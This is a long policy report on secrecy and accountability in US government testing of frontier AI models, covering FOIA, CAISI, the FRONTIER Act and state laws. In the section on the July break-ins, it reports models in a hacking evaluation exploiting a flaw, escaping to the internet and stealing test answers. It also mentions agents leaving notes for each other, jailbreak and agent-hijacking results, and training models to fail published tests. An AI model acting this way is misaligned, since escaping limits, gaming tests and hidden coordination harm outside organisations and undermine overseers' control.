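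Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act only covers information that came from the company. A score that government testers worked out themselves doesn't obviously qualify, unless releasing it would reveal something the company had supplied in confidence.

A nondisclosure agreement doesn't justify refusing a FOIA request, since an agency can't sign away its duties under the Act. After *Argus Leader*, though, a written promise of confidentiality in the agreement is good evidence that exemption 4 applies. Nondisclosure agreements also keep outside testers and the staff of trusted partners from describing what they saw. A tester may need the developer's consent to speak, and the developer's engineers may need the government's. Federal law lets people report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer, even if they reveal a trade secret, but this protection doesn't cover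 an engineer who tells a newspaper that a legal launch was reckless.

### Threat information from companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was in force on December 5, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11. Congress originally enacted it for ten years. It lapsed from September 30 to November 12, 2025, and again for several days in early 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).

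The current extension of the cyber information-sharing law came in a stopgap spending bill (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the law's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has repeatedly opposed extending the law without changes.

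The Act shields companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties when they share information about threats. It also exempts that information from FOIA, and agencies must withhold it "without discretion", so an official can't release a company's report even if they think the public should know about the threat. Governments generally can't use the reports to regulate a company's lawful activities, but they can draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules.

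These terms make sense if the aim is to get companies to report problems quickly. But they handicap regulators, because a developer's report of a weakness in its own product would be useful evidence.

The Act covers technical information such as a software flaw or a method of defeating a security control. A jailbreak plausibly qualifies, but it is much harder to argue that a customer list does. If the Act lapses, reports already made under it stay protected, but companies will have less reason to make new ones. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, is suing to see the August framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying at the launch of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, that without the Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

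### When meetings have to be open

While FOIA covers records, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that include outsiders and give the president or an agency collective advice. Such a group normally needs a published charter, a fairly balanced membership and meetings that the public can attend. Officials can close a meeting for reasons such as discussing classified information, but they have to announce and justify the closure.

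Open-meeting requirements for advisory committees probably don't apply when AI companies go to the White House to review draft rules, because officials can ask several people for their individual views without creating a committee. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each seen a draft of the framework and given feedback. If each company marked up its own copy, officials can say that they consulted three companies separately. If officials had asked the three to agree on a joint text, there would be a much stronger case for opening the meetings to the public.

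The law is more likely to cover the group of about ten people that Trump suggested in September to watch over the companies, if that group includes outsiders and gives advice. But the law generally doesn't apply to bodies that mainly run things instead of advising, so giving the overseers real authority could make it easier for them to meet in private.

### Why the August framework is still unpublished

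Trump's order didn't classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three sources who said that only participating companies would see the details.

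The official's remark did little more than refuse to release the framework. Semafor asked the White House to explain the decision and got no response. In *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not establish whether officials were worried about national security, wanted to avoid outside input or had some other motive. Semafor also reported that officials planned a public event to promote the framework, which would be odd if they were keeping it secret for security reasons.

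Americans for Responsible Innovation replied, in a post quoted by Nolan, that rules for protecting the public can't work if the public doesn't know them. It added that the framework was "not a handshake deal". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". In comments on the AI Now Institute's website, Aya Ibrahim pointed out that the government's evaluations are also secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests are relevant or any good.

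Semafor reported a more practical worry in the industry, that companies that hadn't been briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. This should trouble the administration even if it doesn't care about openness, because the programme depends on companies choosing to take part.

Even the companies involved may not have the final text. They were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). If so, a company can't easily check what it agreed to, and its employees have no copy to leak.

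Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. It said it wanted only the procedures, terms, participants and legal basis, not the classified tests or thresholds. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as "very partly" revealed. Congressional Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

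The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement over the request in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld every page of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them from the government's index:

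- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Officials cited exemptions 1, 3 and 5, the last of which protects internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications.
- A draft executive order from May 24 includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Officials cited exemption 5, and offered no other record of the framework's legal basis.
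- Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI labs which trusted partners could have a model early. Officials cited exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

Some of these claims look weak when applied to the framework. Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which resembles the standard for a top secret document. If the framework was already classified when officials went through it with companies on August 4, everyone in the room should have held a clearance. If only a few lines are classified, officials should be able to black those out. Someone may have classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it, but the 2009 order allowed that only with a senior official's personal involvement.

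Exemption 3 fits even less well, because the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects threat information that companies provide, but the government wrote the framework itself.

Exemption 5 mainly covers discussions before a decision. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency can't use it to hide the rules it actually applies, which lawyers call secret law. The presidential communications privilege is harder to overcome, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected it for an unclassified Obama directive on development aid that officials had circulated widely. Protect Democracy therefore has a decent chance of getting at least part of the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

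The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names. According to the index, officials derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted by developers, which is the kind of information exemption 4 protects. Spies could also use a public list to learn which organisations hold an unreleased model, and they would presumably target the least secure one first.

The index describes these emails as identifying partners "cleared" for access, in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had said only that it told the government about its partners' participation, but the index suggests that officials responded by approving partners.

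### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar first reported in the Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect. He cited unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

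A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda, but that didn't explain why CAISI should stop publishing. Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's earlier work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

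CAISI later posted assessments of Chinese models, so the halt was not complete. These assessments seem to have left out information on the models' propaganda and censorship. On August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing it. ABC News carried a report in November that the centre had stopped publishing. That claim is too broad for the whole period since June, but it may be accurate for the autumn.

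CAISI doesn't need a legal ground to leave the propaganda findings unpublished, because it has no general duty to publish its research. Someone who requested them under FOIA might well get them, since a legal ground for refusing is hard to find. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, so its developer hasn't given CAISI anything in confidence, and a finding that a chatbot repeats official views on Taiwan wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. But the requester would first have to know or guess that the findings existed.

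CAISI staff's informal reports to a White House office, which PBS News described in November, may be even harder to get. If FOIA doesn't cover that office, the public generally can't request its copies until five years after the president leaves office. The public could still request CAISI's own copies, but a spoken briefing would leave no record to request.

### What secrecy protects

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of this work secret. Suppose a government decides that a model is dangerous if it completes 25 of 50 hacking tasks, and a new model can complete 30. If ten of those 30 tasks became public, the developer could train the model to fail them. The model would then score 20 and avoid review while remaining just as useful to a hacker. An honest developer could also spoil the test by accident, because published tasks tend to end up in training data and raise a model's score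 without making it more capable in general.

Test results can also help attackers. Anyone who reads that a model's safeguards fail when a request looks like a university exercise can write requests that way. Software researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works less well if the maker has no reliable fix, and an AI company may be able to block one wording of a jailbreak long before it can block all the similar ones.

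Developers also have a commercial worry. A rival that learned an unreleased model's test score would know how far behind it was and perhaps when to bring forward its own launch. Protect Democracy notes that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so an early test result could also be worth money to investors. Developers share their models voluntarily and might stop after one serious leak.

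These arguments justify hiding particular facts, some only temporarily, but give little reason to hide the date of a test or the rules for choosing partners.

### One evaluation report, divided up

Imagine that the NSA and CAISI test Heron, the model from the last example, and write a six-part report. Heron completes 30 of the 50 tasks, five more than the threshold. The testers also find that it will help with an attack if the user disguises the request as coursework. The developer trains a new classifier and launches the model a week late.

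| Part of the report | Main reason for secrecy | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: 25 tasks | Classified, and a developer could aim just below it | The kinds of ability it measures, but not the number |
| Method | Partly classified; may reveal the developer's systems | Who tested the model, for how long, with what access and with which safeguards |
| Test items | Classified, and useless once developers can train on them | Sample tasks, and old tasks after testers replace them |
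| Score: 30 tasks | Could reveal the threshold; commercially sensitive before launch | "Above the threshold" on launch day, and the number later if it is safe |
| Weakness: the coursework trick | Helps attackers; may count as threat information | The number and severity of weaknesses at launch, with details after repair |
| Action: new classifier, one-week delay | Commercially sensitive before launch | Whether the developer fixed the problem before launch, without technical details |

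The test items should stay secret for longest. Whether to keep the score secret is more debatable. A single score might not reveal the threshold, but if the government published 30 as "above" for Heron and 24 as "below" for another model, readers could work out that the threshold was from 25 to 30. Publishing only "above" or "below" avoids this. The commercial argument for secrecy also weakens after launch, because developers such as OpenAI publish their own models' results on hacking tests, and under *Argus Leader* a company has to treat information as private to keep it confidential.

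Publishing the government's result, even if it says only "above the threshold", would help a hospital choose software. It might also attract a few criminals, but they would learn little from it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both already announced in some detail how good their models are at hacking.

### How the protections add up

Suppose a journalist asks whether Heron's developer fixed the coursework trick before launch. The answer is yes, and disclosing it would reveal no test item or trade secret and would not help an attacker. No single rule clearly protects the answer from disclosure, but the journalist probably still won't get it.

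CAISI's copy of the answer is in a report that also includes the classified threshold, so officials have to review the whole document. They black out the description of the weakness, along with the sentence about the repair because it mentions the same trick. The developer confirmed the repair in an email marked confidential, so officials also have to consider exemption 4. CAISI's staff discussed whether the repair was good enough, and officials withhold that discussion under exemption 5. The engineers who did the work have signed nondisclosure agreements. The NSA may refuse to say whether it has any records.

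Each of these refusals could be reasonable by itself. Officials can also argue that harmless facts become dangerous in combination, and the 2009 order allowed them to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they revealed something new. Officials are sometimes right about this, as with the two scores. But outsiders have trouble challenging the argument, because officials can make it about almost any fact and outsiders can't see the facts it would be combined with.

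FOIA works badly here because it applies to documents that people wrote for other purposes. A better approach would be to require a one-page public record at the end of every review. It could give the model's name, the dates, the agencies involved, whether the result was above the threshold, and whether any serious weakness remained at launch. Officials would write it without classified details, so nobody would have to argue over redactions months later.

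Companies have made much more ambitious disclosures. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and on August 26 the company published a 37-page technical report on what happened and why its safeguards failed. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Protect Democracy cites both in its complaint. OpenAI published its report in about six weeks, even though it had competitors, trade secrets and an embarrassing security failure to consider.

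## Who can check the agencies and the developers

OpenAI voluntarily published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. Few people in the United States can require an AI developer to explain what went wrong, and even fewer can question the NSA about such a failure.

### Who heard about the July break-ins

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. On July 16, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent. The company also told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

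OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal model on a benchmark of hacking skills, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models could reach the outside world only through a program that installs software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and took them from its database.

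The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases the company found, and by September it had reported a fourth.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got out | Through an unknown software flaw | Through internet access left open by mistake |
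| Earliest known signs | Early May | April |
| Who noticed | Disputed | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24 |
| When the victims heard | Hugging Face by July 21, others afterwards | July 27, though one of the three organisations was still out of reach on July 30 |
| When the public heard | July 21 | July 30 |
| Government body the company said it told | None | None |

OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity. A group of state attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI connected the attack to its products only after Hugging Face had caught it and gone to the FBI. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd on their network but did not yet know where it led. Nolan's summary of a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers describes early signs in May, when agents testing an unreleased model had started leaving notes for each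 other in an internal software repository.

Neither company cited a legal duty to tell anyone, and they may not have had one. California's SB 53, the main state law then in force, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), and neither company reported any injuries. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That might apply to OpenAI's agents, though lawyers could dispute it. The public can't use a records request to find out whether either company filed a report in California, because these reports are exempt.

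The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them if Anthropic hadn't looked. Any law that counts a reporting deadline from discovery gives unlimited time to a developer that doesn't read its logs, whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Requiring developers to check test records regularly might do more good than shortening the deadline.

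### What each overseer can do

| | What it may see | What it may order | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models that developers choose to share | Nothing | Developers can withdraw, and the Commerce secretary is its boss |
| Congressional committees | Agency and company records, some of them classified | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | The majority usually controls subpoenas |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Documents from companies, but no changes in policy | The president can dismiss them |
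| Courts | Evidence that bears on a case | Release of records, damages, an end to unlawful conduct | Someone has to sue, and judges often defer on security |
| State regulators | Reports that state law requires from developers | Usually penalties, through a court | They have no right to federal secrets |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nothing | The developer usually sets the terms |
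| Whistleblowers | Whatever they come across at work | Nothing | Fear of dismissal or prosecution |

Congress and the courts have the broadest powers over both developers and federal agencies, but neither follows the work day to day. CAISI can't compel anyone, but it does follow the work day to day.

### CAISI's money and its bosses

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million, although most of the leading developers are American. Liu's proposal for outside testing estimated the running cost of checking models against the classified cyber threshold at $20 million to $50 million a year, two to five times CAISI's whole budget.

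The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns led it for only days in April, the next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. A critical essay on LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also notes that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has left.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could politicise its findings or soften them to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

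CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, so it never had a court's independence. The White House's informal line to CAISI may therefore not change who has final authority, but it does make it harder to tell who exercised it. A finding about a model's biological risks might become milder between the draft and the final version. If the change went through the department's chain of command, an official there approved it, but if it came from a White House phone call, there may be no record of the call.

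The argument about money is plausible, but there is no sign of extra funding yet. Congress sets the budget, and the White House could openly ask for a stronger centre if it wanted one. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. OpenAI is right that the centre needs the money, but it's a little awkward for an examiner to depend on lobbying by a company it examines.

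### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, a few days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

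The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate the government's work so that the United States leads in AI. Trump also said it would protect and improve American lives, but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is meant to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

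By November the White House had said that Trump had formally established the Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. The administration had still not explained how it would monitor whether companies complied with the September accord. The Force might take on that job, but this is a guess.

A president can't give a task force new power over companies just by announcing it, but the Force's members already have some. Bessent's department runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, and Clayton is one of the officials required under NSPM-11 to form security partnerships with developers. The Force could have a good deal of influence without any new legal authority. It is doubtful that it would use that influence to restrain developers, because its main stated purpose is to keep America ahead.

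### When the tester is also the customer

The United States has had this problem before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that officials who wanted more reactors would be too lenient when inspecting them. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Several agencies now both check AI and use or promote it. The NSA's director decides which models need a special review, while the agency uses frontier models and wants access to all of them. NSPM-11 requires the security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff. According to CFR, the memorandum also brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term. The Commerce Department promotes American technology abroad and houses the centre that tests it.

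These roles are documented, but the harm is inferred. No public evidence shows that an agency passed a dangerous model because it wanted to use it, or failed a safe one to punish a supplier. But the results are mostly secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to learn of such a case, and the lack of examples is only weak reassurance.

An agency can be a strict tester of a model it buys when the model's faults would harm the agency itself. A military unit, for example, has a strong interest in finding out whether its model leaks secrets or ignores instructions. It has much less reason to care whether the same model will help a stranger attack a hospital. An agency's testing is therefore likely to be weakest on dangers to the public rather than to the agency.

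Staff who move between developers and agencies create a more personal conflict of interest. The best-documented case is Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was briefly in charge of testing Anthropic's models. The public evidence doesn't establish that Burns would have favoured Anthropic, or that the White House was punishing a company it disliked.

Federal ethics rules already deal with part of this. Officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, and they normally have to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year. These rules are sensible, but they are difficult for a small centre because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned at one of a few companies and may still own shares in it. Someone who joins CAISI from OpenAI might have to stay out of the tests they understand best.

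### Congress, inspectors general and the courts

Classification doesn't have to stop Congress from learning about AI developers' models, at least when the companies are willing to talk. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on their new cyber models to a House committee's staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide called this "proactive engagement".

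After the July break-ins, members of Congress asked harder questions. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident. OpenAI replied on August 31, pointing to its conference talk, its own publications and the outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research. Casar's office called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs.

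Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, then questioned an outside review that OpenAI had relied on. His September letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the review's terms and had allowed data on only one week of the operation (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). If so, OpenAI answered Congress partly by citing a review whose limits it had set.

Members of the minority party can write such letters, but they usually can't issue a subpoena without the majority's help. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, was in a better position when he opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions due by October 1 (TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). A Republican and a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and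 Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*). Interest from both parties makes it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by waiting for control of Congress to change.

All of these letters went to the developer. Checking the agencies is harder. The law requires officials to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but officials could argue that a voluntary review of a commercial product isn't an intelligence activity. Members of Congress who get a classified answer can rarely repeat it, so they may know a test was poor but be unable to explain their concern to voters.

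An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, could examine the agencies' side of these partnerships without waiting for a leak. The NSA, the Commerce Department and the Treasury each have one. The NSA's inspector general could check the director's list of designated models against the test results to see whether the decisions made sense. Inspectors general can read classified files and often publish unclassified summaries of their findings.

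Inspectors general can only recommend changes, and their jobs are not very secure. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some inquiries on national security grounds, though Congress must be told.

The White House has no inspector general. Two of its offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and CAISI reportedly also sends its informal reports to a White House office. As more of the decisions move to the White House, inspectors general can review fewer of them.

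Courts can review much of what the White House does, but only after someone sues, and a company has few grounds for challenging an export order. The class action against OpenAI may reveal more than the letters from Congress do, because plaintiffs whose case survives the early stages can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

METR and Redwood Research did useful work on the Hugging Face incident, but Blumenthal's complaint points to the limits of an invited review. The developer can decide which week of data the reviewers get. Reviewers can say publicly that they wanted more, but those who complain too forcefully may not be invited back. In July, Anthropic was also discussing a review of its own incidents with METR on much better terms, under which METR would have access to all the transcripts.

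Financial auditors, like AI auditors, take money from the companies they check. They are more useful because the law requires audits of public companies, sets standards for those audits and can punish an auditor who signs a false report. AI auditors had no comparable federal rules in 2026. They also can't examine classified findings that the government shared with a developer unless they have the right clearances.

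Whistleblowers can report problems without being asked to by an agency or developer. SB 53 gives employees "enhanced whistleblower protections," according to a California Legislature analysis. The law mainly covers staff who work on serious safety risks, and it protects them when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. Federal employees have separate protections if they go to an inspector general or to Congress. An engineer who learns classified details while helping with an NSA test has to report them through a channel that can lawfully receive them, and could be prosecuted for giving them to a newspaper.

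### What the states can require

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and less time if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries fill a gap in the federal arrangements, which mostly concern models intended for customers.

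According to CalMatters (2025), the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility", and the state publishes only an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. The fines are also small. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers.

New York and Illinois go further. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

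State laws in California, New York and Illinois cannot entitle state officials to see classified information, because federal rules determine who may receive it. California also lets a developer redact parts of its public documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the developer's contract with a federal agency.

If a model escaped from a classified NSA test and someone was hurt, the developer might have to report the incident to California, but it would have to leave out any classified details. A federal contract might even exempt it from reporting. California may share its incident reports with the federal government, but SB 53, a state law, can't require the NSA to share information in return.

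### The FRONTIER Act

State regulators may lose even this role. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace much of the state legislation with federal rules. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The bill would put a new civilian official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of most of the rules. The text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets duties that increase with a company's size:

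- Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report when it launches one, and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows it.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in such spending, would need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The organisation would report at least every six months.

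The last duty is the most ambitious because a verifier would have to report that a safety plan was weak even if the company had followed it perfectly, whereas an auditor could simply confirm that the company had followed it. The developer would still choose the verifier, but the government could revoke the verifier's licence, and the report would have to disclose any serious limit on access.

The bill also counts "loss of control" as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July break-in. Anthropic might have argued that it never lost control of its models, because they used a connection that was open by mistake, but relying on that argument would have risked fines of up to $1 million a day.

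Section 8 deals with emergencies. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which roughly means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If Howard Lutnick had used this power against Anthropic on June 12, it would have worked like this:

1. Lutnick could have acted the same day, but would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order and explain why there was no time to warn Anthropic first.
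2. Congress would have received a copy within three days.
3. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, where the secretary would have had to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The order would have expired after 45 days at most, unless Lutnick replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.

The FRONTIER Act's process is much better than an unexplained letter with no end date. But under the Act, Anthropic couldn't have gone to court until there was a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so they could have started and ended without a judge looking at the evidence.

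Lutnick might not have used section 8 anyway. The bill makes that section the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence. Another secretary could make the same choice and argue that the new limits don't apply. The sponsors could close this gap by applying the limits to any order that takes a frontier model off the market for security reasons.

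The bill is also much tougher on developers than on agencies. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a verifier wouldn't have to assess what the NSA lawfully does with a model. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons could delay its public report, as long as the under secretary gets a copy. The intelligence and armed services committees, whose members know most about the agencies involved, aren't among those that would be told about emergency orders.

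Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's clause blocking state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In a statement, Rep. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to get uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. That is a reasonable aim, but someone has to be able to enforce the standards. According to the LessWrong essay, the bill gives the new office no budget or special hiring powers, while an earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

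### Civilians or spies

According to Nolan, Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* similarly argues against leaving the most important judgements to an intelligence agency whose culture depends on secrecy.

The case for the intelligence agencies is mostly practical. The NSA has the hacking expertise, and the civilian agencies are in poor shape. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. CAISI also has problems. If a model with dangerous hacking skills appeared next week, the NSA could probably test it better than anyone else in government.

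This is a good argument for letting the NSA run the test, but not for letting it decide what happens next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian body, uses classified intelligence about possible attackers when it sets security rules for power plants. An AI regulator could use the NSA's results in the same way, give its reasons in public where possible, and answer to Congress for the decision.

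The FRONTIER Act doesn't quite create such a regulator. The commission's members serve fixed terms, while the new under secretary would be a Commerce official whom the secretary appoints without a Senate vote. Moving oversight to Commerce would take it away from a customer of the AI companies, but Commerce has a duty to promote American business, including those companies.

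## Whether foreign and domestic models are held to the same standard

The Commerce Department promotes American technology, and its testing centre, CAISI, evaluates Chinese competitors. Since September 2025, CAISI has published at least six assessments of Chinese models. NIST's incomplete list of CAISI's updates includes no report from that period on an American model alone. This is a double standard in some ways, but in other ways American developers are treated more harshly.

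### What "the same standard" could mean

A government can treat two models alike or differently in at least five ways:

- **Tests:** whether both models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.
- **Threshold:** whether the same score causes the same concern.
- **Access:** whether testers can examine both models equally closely, for instance before release or without safeguards.
- **Publication:** whether the public learns as much about one as about the other.
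- **Consequences:** whether a bad result leads to the same restrictions.

Suppose CAISI gives an American and a Chinese model the same 50 hacking tasks, and each completes 30. If CAISI publishes the Chinese model's score but sends the American model's score to its developer in confidence, it has tested the models the same way but reported the results differently. The Chinese developer would get worse publicity, but the American developer could still face worse consequences, because it might have to delay its launch when thousands of people have already downloaded the Chinese model.

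### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The first report came out on September 30, 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

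The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The differences in security were much larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions.

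Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that CAISI's report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, so it had no evidence about French or Canadian ones.

The later reports are more restrained:

| Published | Chinese model | American models compared | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
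| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | The best Chinese model so far, but well behind GPT-5 at hacking |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind overall |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with Britain | Not named | Far behind at hacking |

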